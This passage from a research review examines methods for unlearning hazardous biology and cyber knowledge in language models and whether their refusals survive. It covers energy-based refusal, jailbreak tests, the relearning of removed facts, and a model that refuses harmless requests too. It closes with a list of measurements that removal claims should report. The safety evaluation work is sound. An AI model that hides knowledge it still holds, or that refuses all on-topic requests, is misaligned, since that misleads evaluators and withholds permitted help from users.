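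The first term penalises text to be forgotten when its energy is below the limit $m_u$, and the second penalises text to be retained when its energy is above the limit $m_r$. Both limits come from the original model's scores over the vocabulary, with $m_r$ taken from the higher-scoring half and $m_u$ from the lower-scoring half.

Suppose there are only four tokens, with scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2, and $T = 1$. The energy is about −4.15, and the limits are $m_r \approx -4.13$ and $m_u \approx -0.13$. The loss is zero if the text is to be retained and about 16 if it is to be forgotten, in which case training raises the energy. When the trained model answers a question, the method averages the highest energies in the answer. The user receives the refusal if this average is above a threshold halfway between the average limits, here −2.13.

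Subtracting the same amount from every score raises the free energy but leaves the probability of every token unchanged. In the example, subtracting 4.02 from all four scores would raise the energy to −0.13 and reduce the loss to zero. The conference summary of *Distinguishable Deletion* is therefore not quite right to describe free energy as a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. High energy does not guarantee that the model has forgotten anything, so separate tests of knowledge are still necessary.

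In those tests, Yang and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 64.6% to 25.7% in biology and from 39.2% to 27.4% in cybersecurity. MMLU fell from 58.5% to 52.6%, compared with 49.4% under their version of RMU. The original RMU experiment on the same model had lowered MMLU by only one point, but it left more of the biology knowledge in place.

One test of refusal used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method detected all the questions about the material to be forgotten, with or without a jailbreak. A language model rated the replies to those questions 8.68, compared with 0.26 for RMU's. Much of this advantage comes from standard refusals that people wrote or selected in advance, so the ratings are weak evidence of how coherent the model is without them.

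This kind of refusal depends on whether the model has forgotten the content, regardless of whether the request is harmful. It is closer to saying "I don't know" than to refusing on safety grounds, and it would not apply to a dangerous topic the model still knows. Yang and colleagues did not report whether the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests survived. The refusal step also runs outside the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

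### Whether a developer can repair refusal

The argument for concern holds only if developers cannot easily repair the damage that removal does to refusal. CKU and FDCU give some reason to think they can, because brief training made aligned models refuse considerably more often. But those models had not lost their refusals beforehand, so the experiments don't necessarily show that lost refusals are easy to restore.

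Training a model to refuse again may also restore the hazardous knowledge that was removed. Ordinary instruction training, with the life-science material filtered out, brought back most of that knowledge in the RMU version of Qwen3.5, and training on school mathematics did the same in the Llama checkpoint described earlier. If refusal training had a similar effect, a developer would have to check the knowledge again and perhaps repeat the removal, which could damage the new refusals. A small amount of refusal training might avoid this, but the developer would need to measure both refusal and hazardous knowledge to know.

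The problem is less serious when developers remove hazardous knowledge before teaching a model to refuse. Filtered models did not regain this knowledge from ordinary training, so a developer could teach them to refuse afterwards. The ideal models in Sweeney's experiment learned to refuse prompts about secrets they had never known, so a model evidently does not need to know the answer to a question to learn to refuse it.

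Evidence from larger changes to the training data is less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies of models pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, then given safety training. These models were sometimes less resistant to jailbreaks than models pretrained on unfiltered data and given the same safety training. The explanation suggested in those studies is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

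O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data. On this view, a developer could remove detailed virology knowledge without weakening refusal, as long as the model still learned what harmful requests look like. This would explain why filtering worked well for biology and poorly for toxicity. The idea remains a hypothesis because the biology models had no refusals to test.

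It also leaves open whether a model without the knowledge can recognise requests whose danger only an expert would notice. The models from the filtering study are public, so researchers could test this. They could give the unfiltered, strictly filtered and more selectively filtered models the same refusal training, without hazardous facts, and compare how often each refuses obviously dangerous requests and these subtler ones. If the filtered models refused the obvious requests as well as the unfiltered model did but missed more of the subtler ones, refusal would depend partly on the removed knowledge. More refusal training might not fix this, because the model would have no way to tell the subtler requests from ordinary ones. It could learn to refuse everything on the topic, but then it would refuse harmless requests too.

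A developer may accept some of these missed refusals, since a model without the knowledge cannot give much help. They become dangerous when the user supplies the missing information, for instance in a document.

### What a removal claim should report

None of the six methods in this section has main results that cover both hazardous knowledge and refusal of harmful requests in the same trained model. A developer who claims to have removed the knowledge and kept the refusal should report the measurements below. Each is listed with an example of what could go unnoticed without it.

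| Measurement | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge in multiple choice | Knowledge that a model keeps but declines to state, as in one version of IDK-AP |
| Hazardous knowledge in written answers | Correct letters with confused reasoning, as in the RMU checkpoint after its score recovered |
| Refusal on the removed topic | Missed refusals when a user supplies the removed information |
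| Refusal on other dangerous topics | Lost refusals where the model still has the knowledge |
| Refusal of harmless requests, on the topic and elsewhere | A model that refuses everything, as Llama-3-8B did after unlearning with a refusal vector |
| Coherence of written answers | A broken model whose low score looks like forgetting, as with GradDiff |
| Knowledge and refusal after further training | Knowledge that returns, as it did with RMU, or refusals that disappear |

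The tests of knowledge and refusal should use the same questions where possible, before and after removal. Whoever judges the replies needs to separate safety refusals from statements of ignorance and from nonsense, which can't be done by counting refusal phrases. The refusal tests should include both expert requests and plainly worded ones.

Tests that train the model further should start from the exact version the developer plans to release. They should use unrelated text, to detect knowledge that was only suppressed, and also text on the removed topic. Text on the topic can reteach the missing facts, so evaluators should measure how much training the model needs to learn them compared with a model that never learned the subject. The original model should go through the same training as a control, because ordinary training can weaken refusal even when no knowledge has been removed.
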